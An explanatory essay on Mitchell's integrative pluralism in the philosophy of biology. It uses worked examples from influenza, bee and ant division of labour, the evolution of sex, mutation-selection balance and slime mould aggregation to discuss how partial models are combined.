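# Integrative pluralism: combining partial models in biology, and what it means for safety proofs about biological risk

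## Partial models and the views on how they relate

Integrative pluralism is a position in the philosophy of science about how different models of a complex system fit together. It holds that biology will keep needing multiple models, and that scientists explain a particular organism, insect colony or lake by combining several of them for that case rather than replacing them with one theory. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell, of the University of Pittsburgh, has developed the view since the late 1980s. It is part of a longer debate over whether the sciences do, or should, converge on a single account of the world.

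### What a model leaves out

A model is a description that represents some part of the world, such as a set of equations, a simulation, a diagram or a verbal account of a mechanism. Scientists in different fields would model the illness of a child with influenza and a temperature of 39.5 °C in different ways. A virologist would model a population of viruses that enter the cells lining the airways and multiply there until the immune system reduces their numbers. A physiologist would model how the body regulates its temperature. Chemical signals from the immune response raise the temperature that the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, works to maintain, and the child shivers until the blood has warmed to that level. An epidemiologist would model the child's whole town, whose residents pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. In the simplest epidemic models, the number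 of new cases each day is proportional to the number of infected people multiplied by the number of susceptible people.

All of these accounts can be right about the same child. Each is a partial model, a description that represents some of a system's causes or features and leaves out others. For example, the virologist's equations omit the body's temperature control, and the epidemiologist's omit cells. In *Why integrative pluralism?*, Mitchell points out that a human being is at once the host of a parasite, a consumer in an ecosystem, the expression of a set of genes and a warm-blooded animal that keeps its temperature steady, and that all of these descriptions are true.

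Models also contain idealisations, which are simplifications that the modeller knows to be false. The epidemiologist's multiplication rule treats the town as perfectly mixed, as if every resident were equally likely to meet every other, though children mostly meet their families and classmates. In population genetics, the Hardy–Weinberg theorem states that the proportions of gene variants in a population stay constant from one generation to the next under certain conditions, one of which is that the population is infinite. No such population exists, as Plutynski notes in *Sometimes You Ride the Pegasus, Sometimes You Take the Road*, but biologists use the theorem as a baseline. They measure how far a real population departs from it, then look for selection, mutation or chance to explain the difference.

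In Mitchell's view, a model must always leave things out to be useful, in physics as much as in biology. Mitchell compares models to maps. A full-scale map of a town would be as useless for finding city hall as a map that showed the whole town as a dot. In *The landscape of integrative pluralism* (2023), Mitchell adds that a model with every feature at every scale would duplicate the system, so using it would be little better than studying the system directly.

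The physiologist's model and the virologist's model do not contradict each other, because each describes only what its own cause does when nothing else interferes. They are harder to apply to an actual child, in whom the causes interact. Fever temperatures slow the growth of some viruses, so the physiologist's variable belongs in the virologist's equations. A feverish child also stays home from school, which changes the contact rate that the epidemiologist had taken as given. Philosophers have given quite different accounts of how to relate such models.

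### Reduction and unification

Reduction means deriving a higher-level account, say of a cell, from a lower-level one, say of its molecules. In Ernest Nagel's classic 1961 account, a theory reduces to a more basic theory when its laws follow logically from the basic theory's assumptions and "bridge principles" that translate the first theory's terms into those of the second. In the standard example from physics, once we equate the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its moving molecules, laws about heat follow from laws about motion. A reductionist about the fever would expect a sufficiently complete theory of molecules, with translations for terms like "shivering" and "infected", to yield the physiologist's laws and eventually the epidemiologist's. Brigandt, in *Integration in Biology*, describes Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam's 1958 "layer-cake" picture, in which sociology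 reduces to biology, biology to chemistry and chemistry to microphysics.

Reductionism is attractive because there is one world and everything in it consists of matter, so a full description of the smallest parts and how they combine ought to be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* reports that for decades philosophers of biology tested this idea mainly by asking whether classical genetics, the science of inherited traits that began with Mendel, reduces to molecular biology. Brigandt describes two recurring objections. One is that the effect of a stretch of DNA depends on its surroundings in the cell and the organism, so the sequence alone does not entail the trait. The other is that many different molecular arrangements can make one variant of a gene dominant over another, and no single molecular description captures what "dominant" means to a geneticist.

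A reductionist can reply that these difficulties are practical and that the derivation remains possible in principle. Mitchell concedes that failures to date do not settle the matter. She does not dispute that everything is physical (physicalism), but she argues that this does not make every good description derivable from the descriptions of physics. She calls that further thesis "physics-ism". Physics, too, represents only some features of its objects. Two partial descriptions of one system may represent different features, in which case nothing guarantees that either can be translated into the other. Mitchell concludes only that we have no general reason to expect reduction to succeed, not that it must fail in any given case.

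Unification is a different aim. It brings many phenomena under one theory or pattern of explanation, which need not come from a lower level. Michael Friedman (1974) and Philip Kitcher (1981) made it central to their accounts of scientific explanation. Kitcher held that a science progresses by explaining more phenomena with fewer patterns of argument. Darwin, for example, explained the beaks of Galápagos finches, the breeds of English pigeons and the shapes of orchids as results of selection acting on small heritable differences.

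Mitchell accepts that such unifications are real achievements but denies that fewer patterns are always better. "Natural selection" covers processes that can favour different traits. When a population is far below the number its environment can support, selection favours individuals that produce many offspring; near the limit, it favours those whose offspring survive. Mitchell cites a 1992 survey by Stephen Stearns of studies on how fecundity and survival relate. Of 41 field studies, 23 found a negative relation, 4 found a positive one, and the rest found no significant relation. Of 22 laboratory studies, 7 found a negative relation and 5 a positive one. A biologist who wants to know what finches and orchids have in common can ignore these differences, but they may be what matters most when predicting the fate of a particular population.

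### Kinds of pluralism

Pluralists consider a variety of models a normal and often permanent feature of good science, but they disagree about how the models relate to each other.

Isolationist pluralism is the view that models answering different questions can be left separate. Mitchell uses this name for one reading of the "levels of analysis" that the biologist Paul Sherman set out in 1988, building on earlier distinctions by Ernst Mayr and Nikolaas Tinbergen. Sherman sorted biological questions into four levels: a trait's evolutionary origin, its present contribution to survival and reproduction, its development over an individual's life, and the mechanism that produces it. He wrote that competition "appropriately occurs within and not among levels". On this view, a biologist who explains fever as a defence against infection is not a rival of one who explains it as a response of the hypothalamus.

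That is a sensible way to stop pointless quarrels, but Mitchell objects to the further inference that researchers at one level can ignore the others. If fever slows a virus, for example, an account of why fever evolved needs facts about the mechanism. *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations* (Shaw 2016) describes a more metaphysical version of this worry, which the philosopher Adrian Cussins raised in 1992. Cussins argued that pluralists treat levels as autonomous, which makes no sense in a single world where people consist of cells and cells of molecules. Shaw replies that the objection does not apply to Mitchell's pluralism, because it does not treat levels as autonomous.

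"Anything goes" pluralism is at the other extreme. The name comes from Paul Feyerabend, who argued in *Against Method* (1975) that no fixed rules of method hold across the history of science. Mitchell reads him as endorsing every method as equally good, and objects that we would then have to keep every theory a research community produces, even when the theories contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) observes that attacks on "anything goes" tend to target a straw man, since present-day relativists usually accept standards of evaluation that depend on context. The phrase is still useful as a label for a position to avoid.

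Integrative pluralism is an attempt to keep the variety of models while avoiding both extremes, mainly by distinguishing a model from its application. Plurality among models is harmless and likely to last, because each model describes one possible cause under idealised conditions. In an actual case the causes operate together, so scientists have to integrate the models, that is, use several of them together to explain or predict one system. The resulting explanation must meet a strict standard. Shaw quotes the claim of Mitchell and the historian of biology Michael Dietrich that "in any given case only one answer will map onto the actual processes". For example, two incompatible accounts of why this child's fever lasted nine days cannot both be correct, even though the virologist's and physiologist's models can coexist indefinitely.

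Plutynski was unconvinced that this is a separate position. In a review of *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism*, Plutynski asked what the view is "other than a very cautious endorsement of explanatory or theoretical unification", given that one can favour local unifications without believing in the unity of all science. The objection has some merit, since Mitchell allows for local unifications and partial reductions. But a cautious unifier hopes that the number of models will eventually fall as knowledge grows, while Mitchell expects it to rise as biologists study the parts of complex systems in more detail. She also does not expect a successful explanation of one case to make the models that went into it obsolete.

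### From the evolutionary synthesis to integrative pluralism

Biology once had a strong candidate for a unifying theory. In the early twentieth century, many biologists doubted that Darwin's natural selection could work because they thought inheritance would blend away useful variation in each generation. From 1918, the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that if inheritance works through discrete Mendelian genes, the variation persists and selection can act on it. By the 1940s, biologists had used such results to build a common framework, known as the evolutionary synthesis or Modern Synthesis. Stoltzfus (2017), in *Why we don't want another "Synthesis"*, describes the original synthesis as a definite, falsifiable theory in which evolution is smooth adaptive change, produced as selection shifts the frequencies of many gene variants of small effect, with no direct part for new mutations.

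Molecular data challenged this picture in the 1960s. Experiments revealed so much genetic variation within and between species that it seemed inconsistent with models in which selection acts on all or most mutations (Hahn 2008). Motoo Kimura in 1968, and Jack King and Thomas Jukes in 1969, proposed that most molecular changes are neutral, meaning they don't affect survival or reproduction, and that they spread by chance through genetic drift.

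The mathematics of drift differs in kind from an argument about adaptation because it does not depend on what a gene does for the organism. Suppose a population has N individuals, each with two copies of every gene, and neutral mutations arise at a rate μ per copy in each generation. Then 2Nμ new neutral mutations appear per generation. Since chance alone determines which of them spread, each has a probability of 1/(2N) of eventually spreading to the whole population. Multiplying the two gives μ, so neutral changes accumulate at the mutation rate whatever the size of the population.

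Biologists argued for decades over how much molecular change is neutral. The debate interested philosophers because it left two styles of explanation side by side. In *Integration without Unification* (2006), Mitchell and Dietrich took this as evidence against the ideal of a unified biology. They argued that drift has a large role at the molecular level while selection predominates in the evolution of bodily form, and that a defender of selection as the one important mechanism could keep the theory unified only by refusing to count drift as something that needed explaining. They also argued that explanations at each level need to take account of the other, because changes in bodies depend on changes in genes.

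By then Mitchell had been working towards this position for some twenty years. Her early papers dealt with functional explanation in evolutionary biology and anthropology. In the 1990s she turned to the many competing models of how social insects divide their labour, some of which she built with the biologist Robert Page. *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism* (2003) drew this work together. Mitchell pointed out that many sciences keep their competing models as they mature, contrary to the common explanation that a science has many models because it is young. The number of models seems to increase with the complexity of the subject, with fewer rival models of the chemical bond than of the insect colony, and more of human social behaviour than of either. A second book, *Unsimple Truths* (2009), extended the argument to the sciences of complex systems generally and to policy.

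### Integration between fields

Other philosophers had come to similar views by studying how fields of biology connect. Lindley Darden and Nancy Maull introduced the idea of an "interfield theory" in 1977. Their best-known example is the chromosome theory of inheritance. Mendelian geneticists had followed traits across generations, and cytologists had looked at the contents of cells. Around 1920, the theory that chromosomes carry the genes connected the two fields without reducing either to the other. Among other things, it explained that some traits tend to be inherited together because their genes lie close to each other on one chromosome.

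Darden and Maull still called this unification. Brigandt traces how the word gave way to "integration", partly because "unification" suggests that fields merge and stay merged. William Bechtel's 1993 study of modern cell biology shows why that is misleading. The new discipline integrated work from several older ones, but it also separated its members from their former colleagues. Later writers considered the integration of data and experimental methods as well as explanations. In *Beyond reduction and pluralism*, Brigandt argues that scientists need integration to solve particular problems, and that it is not a goal in its own right. They may combine a concept from one field with a method from another for a single purpose, with no lasting synthesis.

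Integration can also fail. Brigandt cites Maureen O'Malley's study of attempts to fit the evolution of bacteria and other simple cells into the traditional tree of life. The ancestry of these cells forms networks as well as branches, and the attempts failed, though biologists learned a good deal from them. Deulofeu and Suárez (2023) argue more generally, from other biological cases, that integration in Mitchell's sense is sometimes undesirable or impossible and suits only a certain class of complex systems. Even the sympathetic survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that philosophers have yet to work out what integration amounts to in practice and when it succeeds.

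Those conditions matter to anyone who has to act on the predictions of combined models, whether to plan for an epidemic or, as some researchers now propose, to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause biological harm. If no single theory covers a living system, how do scientists use partial models of it together, and how far can anyone trust the result?

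## The argument for several models, from insect colonies

Mitchell gives two reasons to expect biology to keep its many models. The first concerns representation and would apply to any science. The second is that living things are complex and have particular histories. Her main example for both is how bees and ants divide the work of a colony.

### The argument from partiality

The general argument has five steps:

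1. Everything in the world consists of matter, and all the sciences study the same world.
2. Every scientific representation is partial, including those of physics.
3. Two partial representations of one object may include different features, so nothing guarantees that anyone can translate one into the other.
4. Reduction needs such a translation, because a law about bees can follow from a theory of molecules only if the theory has some equivalent for the terms in the law.
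5. The fact that everything is physical therefore does not imply that every good description reduces to a description in physics.

Suppose a physiologist models how a hormone's level changes in a single honeybee as she ages, while an ecologist models how many bees leave the hive to forage each day. Both models may be accurate, but the number of foragers cannot be derived from the physiologist's variables, because they do not include the supply of nectar or the behaviour of the other bees.

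The two models describe the same hive, so they must not contradict each other. Mitchell accepts this requirement, but two models can be consistent without either being derivable from the other. For example, a city's street map is consistent with its bus timetable, but nobody could work out the timetable from the map.

### The reductionist's reply

A reductionist would blame the problem on the physiologist's narrow choice of variables. A description of every particle in the hive and the surrounding meadow would also cover the nectar and the other bees, and it should imply the number of foragers. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only limited computing power and limited human minds prevent us from deriving everything from microphysics.

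The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made the reply more precise, and Mitchell examines his version in detail. Kim assumes that every material object has a unique and complete description in terms of its smallest parts. He then redefines higher-level properties by their physical causes and effects. Pain, for instance, is whatever state results from tissue damage and leads to winces and groans. Some state in the complete description must fill that role, so "pain" does not name an additional cause.

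Mitchell rejects the assumption that such a description exists, repeating her point that a complete model would be a duplicate of the system. A duplicate hive would send out the right number of foragers, but a biologist would have to count them, just as with the original. Sticker (2026) argues similarly in *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* that explanation depends on omission. A record of the motion of every molecule in a gas does not by itself provide the concept of temperature. To get that, a physicist has to group the many arrangements with the same average energy and ignore the differences between them.

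This is a good answer to anyone who thinks physics could replace biology in practice, but a weaker one to the claim about implication. A reductionist can agree that nobody could use the complete description and still maintain that it would imply every fact about the hive.

In an earlier essay, Mitchell addresses that claim with an example from the philosopher John Dupré. When a person types the letter "b", an electron in the typing finger moves. If earlier events among particles were enough to move it, the person's intention seems to have contributed nothing, and a full explanation could leave the intention out. Dupré argues that because reductions in biology and psychology fail, the particle-level causes cannot be complete. Mitchell thinks this conclusion is premature, since past failures cannot show that reduction is impossible. She grants that a single, complete physical process lies behind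 the keystroke, but she denies that any one theory represents all of it, because local circumstances always form part of the cause and physical theory does not cover them.

She also argues that the arrangement of matter has effects of its own. If "the physical level" means only the material, it leaves out the arrangement and is not causally complete. If it includes the arrangement, then cells and colonies are physical too, and the smallest parts have no special status. Plutynski asks how we could know that such structural features can't be explained from lower levels, even in principle. The question is fair because a reductionist's complete description would list the position of every particle, and so would include the arrangement.

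Mitchell's argument therefore shows that scientists cannot expect any one model they can actually build to imply all the others, and this is enough to justify keeping several. The argument does not rule out that the facts about particles determine the facts about hives.

### Complexity and history

Partial models would be easy to combine if the effects they describe simply added together. To predict the path of a charged particle, a physicist calculates the gravitational and electromagnetic forces separately and adds them. Experimenters often work the same way. They isolate each part of a system, measure its contribution, and then combine the contributions.

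Mitchell argues that this plan often fails for organisms because what a part does depends on its context. After a brain injury, for example, other regions may take over the work of the damaged one. An experimenter who removed a part and saw little change might wrongly conclude that the part had done nothing.

In her 2003 book, Mitchell distinguishes three ways living systems are complex. First, they have many parts in a non-random organisation. Second, they change through feedback, so a small disturbance sometimes has a small effect and sometimes a drastic one. On a damaged coral reef, for example, the coral may grow back directly, or large algae may take over and stay indefinitely. Third, evolution has produced many different solutions to similar problems. Kangaroos in Australia fill much the same role as antelopes do elsewhere, but with very different bodies and ways of reproducing.

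This last kind of diversity comes from history. Mutations arise at random with respect to an organism's needs, and each adaptation a lineage evolves affects which changes are open to it later. Chance events also matter, such as the meteor impact that probably ended the dinosaurs. As a result, most biological generalisations hold only for some organisms and some periods. Under Mendel's rule, for example, half of an organism's sex cells carry one variant of a gene and half carry the other. This could not have been true of anything before sexual reproduction evolved, and it has exceptions even now because some genes bias their own transmission.

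Mitchell concludes that being a law is a matter of degree. Her scale runs from the conservation of mass-energy, through Mendel's rule, to an accidental truth such as "all the coins in this pocket are copper". Plutynski finds it counterintuitive to count the statement about coins as a law to any degree, and points out that the scale does not show what makes a generalisation explanatory. But it does raise the practical question of how far a model that works for one species will work for another.

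### How a colony divides its work

A colony of social insects may contain thousands of workers, who clean the nest, feed the young, tend the queen, build, guard and forage. Younger workers usually work inside the nest and older ones outside. Some workers specialise while others do many different jobs. When the colony's needs change, workers move to the tasks that have become urgent, although no insect directs them.

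Biologists have explained the division of labour in insect colonies in many ways. Mitchell lists accounts of how it benefits the colony, the individual or the gene, accounts of the hormones that change as a worker ages, and several models of self-organisation, in which order arises from interactions among the insects without an overall plan. Besides self-organisation, the causes that biologists have modelled include genetic diversity and learning.

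A honeybee queen mates with many males, so the workers in one hive have different fathers and may inherit different inclinations. *A Monist Proposal* (Bolinska, 2022) describes Mitchell's account, in which a model based on genetic diversity represents the workers as differing only in their genes. A model based on learning represents them as differing only in what they have learned. For instance, a bee that has foraged successfully might become more inclined to forage again.

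Mitchell and Page's self-organisation models represent the colony as a network of switches. Each bee is "on" when she is working at a task and "off" otherwise, and she switches on when a stimulus passes her own threshold. Some simulations used networks of 100 switches with random thresholds. According to Plutynski, the simulations showed that this simple feedback can lead to a stable division of roles.

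Many models of this type replace the abrupt switch with a probability. The chance P that an insect takes up a task is

P = sⁿ / (sⁿ + tⁿ)

where s is the strength of the stimulus, t is the insect's threshold, and n determines how sharply the response rises around the threshold. When the stimulus equals the threshold, P is always one half.

Suppose the task is cleaning, the stimulus s is the amount of debris in the nest, and n = 2. One bee has a threshold of 2 and another a threshold of 10. When s = 5, the first bee cleans with probability 25/(25 + 4), or about 0.86, and the second with probability 25/(25 + 100), or 0.20. The first bee therefore does most of the cleaning, which keeps debris below the second bee's threshold and leaves the second bee free for other jobs. If the first bee dies, debris accumulates. Once s reaches 20, the second bee cleans with probability 400/(400 + 100), or 0.80,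 so the same rule that produces specialists also lets the colony replace them.

The value of n has a large effect. With n = 8, the two probabilities at s = 5 are more than 0.999 and about 0.004, so the bees behave almost exactly like on-off switches.

The formula does not explain why the two bees have different thresholds. In a purely genetic model, a bee would inherit her value of t and keep it for life. In a model based only on learning, all bees would start with the same t, and it would fall in those who happened to practise. Each modeller holds fixed something that another studies. A modeller of self-organisation, for example, can take the spread of thresholds as given and study how s rises and falls as the bees work.

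Like the models of the feverish child, these don't conflict with each other, but the causes they describe interact in a real hive. A bee with a low inherited threshold cleans more often, so she gets more practice, and her threshold falls further. A biologist who estimated the genetic and learning effects separately and then added them would miss this interaction.

### Why ants may need a different mix

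Ants divide their labour much as bees do. Mitchell notes that an individual ant's work also varies with age, learning and circumstances. But an ant colony usually has negligible genetic diversity compared with a bee colony, so a self-organisation model in which thresholds vary because of inherited differences would often fail for ants.

If every worker had a threshold of 5, the formula would give each one a probability of 0.5 of taking up the task at s = 5. Chance alone would decide who worked on a given day, and no worker would be a specialist. The thresholds of real ants must differ for some reason outside the formula, such as age or experience, and an explanation of specialization has to include a model of that cause.

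Even the contrast between bees and ants doesn't always hold. Mitchell cites a 1999 study by Jacobus Boomsma and colleagues, who found nearly as much genetic diversity in one species of ant as in honeybees. To choose the right mix of models, a biologist therefore needs a measurement of the diversity in the species concerned, not just the name of its group.

A unified model could include genetic diversity as a variable, set high for honeybees and low for most ants. Mitchell's view allows this, and such a model would be useful for comparing the two. But different lineages have also evolved different causes. Some ants, for example, have workers of very different sizes that do different jobs, while honeybees do not. A model that covered every social insect would need a growing list of optional parts, and a biologist would still have to do the work of integration by finding out which parts to use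 for each species.

### Does the view collapse into monism?

Mitchell holds that there is only one true integrated explanation for honeybees and only one for leaf-cutting ants. Several critics conclude that her view is not really pluralist. Monism, the opposing view, holds that a science should ultimately aim for a single, complete account of its subject. If several models are allowed only as parts of an explanation, and each actual colony has one correct explanation, a monist could seemingly accept everything Mitchell says.

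Bolinska finds this objection in Plutynski's review, in work by the philosopher Carla Fehr, and in work by Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters, who edited the collection *Scientific Pluralism* (2006). In a review of the book, David Hull quotes the editors' remark that modest forms of pluralism are hard to tell apart from a sophisticated monism.

Mitchell's own argument from partiality provides part of a reply. If every representation leaves things out, the integrated explanation of a hive does too. It is true in that it correctly identifies the causes that matter for a certain question, but it is not the complete account a monist hopes for. A beekeeper asking why few bees are foraging this week and a geneticist asking why some families of workers forage more than others could each integrate models of the same hive and reach different explanations. Both could be correct, provided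 they did not contradict each other.

Fehr's objection goes further, because she doubts that integration is an improvement even in a single case. Her example is the evolution of sex, which is puzzling because sexual females multiply more slowly than asexual ones. If each asexual female leaves two daughters, their number doubles every generation. If each sexual female leaves one daughter and one son, the number of sexual females stays the same. Other things being equal, asexual females should quickly take over. According to Hull, Fehr notes that biologists have offered more than twenty explanations since Darwin for why they have not, and she examines three of them.

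The first is Muller's ratchet. An asexual mother passes on all of her harmful mutations, and new ones arise from time to time. If the individuals with the fewest mutations happen to die without offspring, the lineage has no easy way to recreate them, so its load of mutations increases step by step. Sexual parents can have children with fewer harmful mutations than either parent. Suppose each parent carries four, all in different genes and each on only one of the parent's two copies. If the child inherits them independently, with an even chance of receiving each of the eight, it will receive four on average, but fewer than four in about 36% of cases.

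The second explanation is that sex lets organisms repair damaged DNA during meiosis, the type of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The third, the Red Queen hypothesis, is that parasites evolve to attack the most common types of host, and sex keeps producing rare types that they are not yet adapted to.

As Bolinska explains, these models differ in more than the cause they describe. Muller's ratchet is an account of selection between groups that works best in small populations with a high rate of harmful mutation, and it helps to explain why few asexual species are ancient. The DNA-repair model concerns a benefit to individuals and describes the biochemistry of their cells. Fehr (2006), in *Explanations of the evolution of sex*, argues that each account explains only in its own context, and that no single framework can cover them all. Classifying them all as descriptions of mechanisms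 does not help, because their explanatory power comes from the particular kind of mechanism that each describes. Merging them would lose information that each model was designed to bring out.

Biologists have had some success in combining theories of sex. *A pluralist approach to sex and recombination* (1999) proposed that they stop treating the theories as rivals and study how mutations and environmental pressures such as parasites might work together. Muller's ratchet turns fastest in small populations, so a parasite that repeatedly reduces an asexual lineage to small numbers could plausibly speed it up. About two decades later, the review *Why Sex?* found surprisingly few studies that had followed the proposal, probably because it is difficult to test several mechanisms at once. Those few suggested that the interaction between parasites and harmful mutations may be important.

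So integration can reveal something about sex that no single model contains, which counts against a general rule of keeping the explanations apart. But Fehr is partly right, because a biologist needs to understand the ratchet and the parasites separately to see how one could strengthen the other.

Bolinska suggests revising Mitchell's view to account for Fehr's point. Scientists would integrate the partial models to explain a particular colony, but would also keep them afterwards, because a full understanding of that colony requires both the integrated model and the partial ones. For example, of two bees with a threshold of 2, one may have inherited it and the other may have acquired it through practice. At s = 5 the integrated model gives both a probability of 0.86, so a biologist who keeps only that result loses the difference between them. That difference matters for predicting how a hive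 with only one father would behave, or how much of the division of labour would survive if the experienced workers died.

A monist might answer that a well-built integrated model keeps its causes in separate terms, so that a biologist can recover each partial model by setting the other terms to zero. This seems right for inherited thresholds and learning, and the repaired view then differs from monism in little more than emphasis. The answer is less convincing for models at different levels. An evolutionary account of why varied colonies leave more descendants describes a population of colonies over many generations, so a biologist could not recover it by setting terms to zero in a model of one hive.

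How much pluralism remains therefore depends on the subject. Bolinska herself argues that the repair cannot be made for models of protein structure, where she defends a "modest monism".

Another criticism, made by Van der Merwe (2023) in *How pluralistic is pluralism really?*, is that Mitchell contradicts herself. She has extended her pluralism to the philosophy of science, where she now accepts several equally legitimate ways of understanding what scientists do, yet she presents integrative pluralism as better than its rivals. Van der Merwe recommends that philosophers treat pluralism as a short-term strategy for reaching a unified understanding. The tension is real, but Mitchell could remove it by giving up the extension to philosophy, which her claims about bees and ants do not depend on.

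### Systematicity and depth

According to Miłkowski's *A Delicate Balancing Act* (2024), integrative pluralists want explanations to have both systematicity, which means that they form a coherent whole, and depth, which means understanding both the overall pattern and the local details. Miłkowski uses a case study from cognitive science to argue that the demand for unity conflicts with the commitment to preserve a patchwork of partial explanations. He calls the resulting position unstable, though not fundamentally flawed.

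The conflict arises in research on division of labour in insects. A biologist who wants a coherent account has reason to rewrite every model in common terms, such as stimuli and thresholds, but each rewrite may lose details, such as how a hormone changes a bee's sensitivity. Keeping every detail, however, may leave the biologist with good models and no account of how they fit together.

Sticker replies that systematicity and depth come from different relations between models. Some models are limiting cases of others, as Newton's mechanics is of Einstein's when speeds are far below that of light. Sticker calls this relation vertical and regards it as the source of systematicity, because the newer theory includes what was right in the older one. In other cases, one description can't legitimately be derived as a limit of the other. A traffic jam, for example, travels backwards along a road as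 a wave. The wave has properties that no single car has, and the concepts needed to describe it appear only when we consider the traffic as a whole. Sticker calls this relation horizontal and regards it as the source of depth. If the two virtues come from different relations, they need not compete.

A network of on-off switches is the limiting case of the smooth threshold formula as n becomes very large, so those two models are vertically related and a biologist can move between them easily. The evolutionary account of varied colonies and the threshold model of a single hive appear to be horizontally related.

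The trouble Miłkowski describes comes from the horizontal pairs, however, and Sticker's reply is incomplete for these pairs. The fact that neither model is a limit of the other explains why both should be kept, but not how a biologist should use them together when both apply to the same colony, for instance when selection over many generations has shaped workers' current thresholds. Sticker accepts that scientists cannot use the framework to decide which description to adopt for a given purpose, and leaves that choice to each field.

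## Three ways of combining partial models

Mitchell thinks scientists combine models in different ways for different systems. After studying joint work on development, evolution and culture, Mitchell proposed three types of integration as working hypotheses. With mechanical rules, scientists calculate the joint effect of causes that act independently. In local theoretical unification, they put a few interacting processes into one model. In explanatory concrete integration, they assemble whatever bears on one particular system, such as a single lake or patient.

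### Mechanical rules

A mechanical rule combines the separate predictions of two or more models, usually by adding them. For example, the mass of a cluster of proteins is the sum of the masses of the proteins in it. Mitchell thinks such rules suit causes that are additive and act on the same things over similar periods. Her biological example is the geneticist Sewall Wright's treatment of mutation and selection, which both change how common a gene variant, or allele, is from one generation to the next.

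Consider an allele that harms its carriers in a population of haploid organisms, which have one copy of each gene. Let q be the fraction of the population that carries it. Mutation turns normal copies into harmful ones at a rate u per generation. While the allele is rare, nearly all copies are normal, so mutation adds about u to q in each generation. Carriers leave fewer offspring than other individuals, by a fraction s, so selection removes about sq. Adding the two effects gives

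change in q per generation ≈ u − sq

The frequency stops changing when the two terms cancel, at q = u/s. If u = 0.00001 and s = 0.01, then q = 0.001, so one individual in a thousand carries the allele. Below that frequency, the allele becomes more common. At q = 0.0005, for instance, mutation adds 0.00001 and selection removes only 0.000005. At q = 0.002, selection removes 0.00002, twice what mutation adds, and the allele becomes rarer.

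Most animals are diploid, with two copies of each gene. If the allele is recessive, it harms only individuals with two harmful copies, a fraction q² of a randomly mating population. Selection removes about sq² per generation, so mutation and selection balance at q = √(u/s), or about 0.032. The allele is some thirty times more common than before, although the mutation rate and the harm are the same. If a single copy does even a tenth as much harm as two, the frequency settles near 0.009. A biologist therefore can't use the rule without knowing how dominant the allele is. That isn't in the mutation model and has to come from breeding experiments or from knowing what the gene does.

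The rule also assumes a large population. In a haploid population of 100, a frequency of 0.001 would amount to a tenth of a carrier. In most generations no individual would carry the allele, and whenever a new mutation produced it, how long it lasted would depend largely on chance.

### When effects do not add up

A mechanical rule can fail even when biologists have measured each cause accurately. Suppose that deleting either of two yeast genes alone leaves the cells growing at 0.9 times the normal rate. If the genes act independently, the second deletion should remove a tenth of the remaining growth, so the double mutant should grow at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times the normal rate. This rule is still additive, because multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms. Adding the two losses directly would give 0.80, so a biologist has to choose a scale before deciding whether two genes interact.

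For some pairs of genes, the double mutant dies. This often happens when two genes can do the same job, since the cell survives the loss of either one but not of both. The double mutant grows better than expected when both genes belong to one chain of reactions. The first deletion breaks the chain, so the second makes little further difference, and the double mutant still grows at about 0.9.

In 2016 Michael Costanzo and colleagues published *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, which maps these interactions across most yeast genes. They used robots to cross strains that each had one altered gene, producing millions of double mutants. For genes that yeast cannot live without, they used weakened versions instead of deletions. They then compared the size of each colony with the size that multiplication predicted. The rule worked for most pairs, but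 hundreds of thousands departed from it in each direction. In 2018 Elena Kuzmin and colleagues extended the method to triple mutants and found interactions that the pairs did not account for, so even a complete table of pairs would not always predict the effect of three changes.

Mitchell uses the slime mould to show how adding up the behaviour of parts can fail. While food is plentiful, the slime mould lives as separate amoebae that eat bacteria and reproduce by dividing. When food runs short, a chemical signal stops the division and tens of thousands of amoebae crawl together into a single body. Some of the cells form a stalk and others become spores, which spread to new places and start the cycle again. A biologist who studied well-fed amoebae one at a time and added up their behaviour would predict a declining number of hungry amoebae, and would have no reason to expect them to form a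 stalk.

### Local theoretical unification

When causes interact, scientists can build a joint model that represents the interaction. In 1970 Evelyn Fox Keller and Lee Segel built one for how slime mould amoebae gather. If movement and the chemical that attracts the amoebae were modelled separately, the amoebae would wander at random until they were evenly spread, and the chemical would break down at a steady rate. In the joint model, the amoebae release the chemical and also crawl towards higher concentrations of it. A small cluster that forms by chance therefore releases more of the chemical than its surroundings and attracts more amoebae, while random wandering disperses the cluster and the breakdown of the chemical weakens its signal.

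Let a be the density of the amoebae, f the rate at which each one releases the chemical, χ the strength of the attraction, D the rate of random wandering and k the rate at which the chemical breaks down. In a large enough area, clusters grow when

χfa > Dk

If D, k and f are all 1 and χ is 0.5, in suitable units, the critical density is 2. Any chance cluster disperses at a density of 1, but at a density of 3 clusters grow and the population gathers. Neither separate model contains this threshold, because it depends on how movement and signalling affect each other.

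A local unification combines a small number of processes, and a description of how they interact, into a model that applies wherever those processes dominate. Keller and Segel's model explains only how cells gather, not how they later become stalk or spores. Mitchell compares this type of integration with the unification that Friedman and Kitcher recommended, but she thinks its proper scope depends on the system and the scientist's purpose. One of her examples is a food web model that includes the effects of both predators and nutrients.

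Joint models become hard to build as the number of processes grows. Two processes form one pair that could interact, ten form 45 and thirty form 435, and a modeller may need separate measurements for each pair. If the processes also run at very different speeds or belong to different sciences, there may be no common set of equations that covers them all.

### Explanatory concrete integration

Mitchell thinks scientists turn to the remaining type when a system is highly complex and they have an urgent practical purpose. They stop trying to model a whole class of systems and assemble what they need to model just one. Her main example is a model of Lake Erie that combines the lake's chemistry, plankton, mussels and fish.

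A doctor does something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose that the child with influenza has a fever that falls on the fourth day, returns on the sixth and lasts until the ninth. The virologist's model explains the fall on the fourth day, since the immune system is clearing the virus by then. The doctor suspects that the fever returned because influenza damaged the lining of the child's airways and bacteria then infected the lungs. A chest X-ray and a sample of the child's phlegm support this, and the fever falls after the child starts an antibiotic. The doctor's explanation combines models of viral growth, bacterial infection, temperature control and the drug's action, using evidence about this child.

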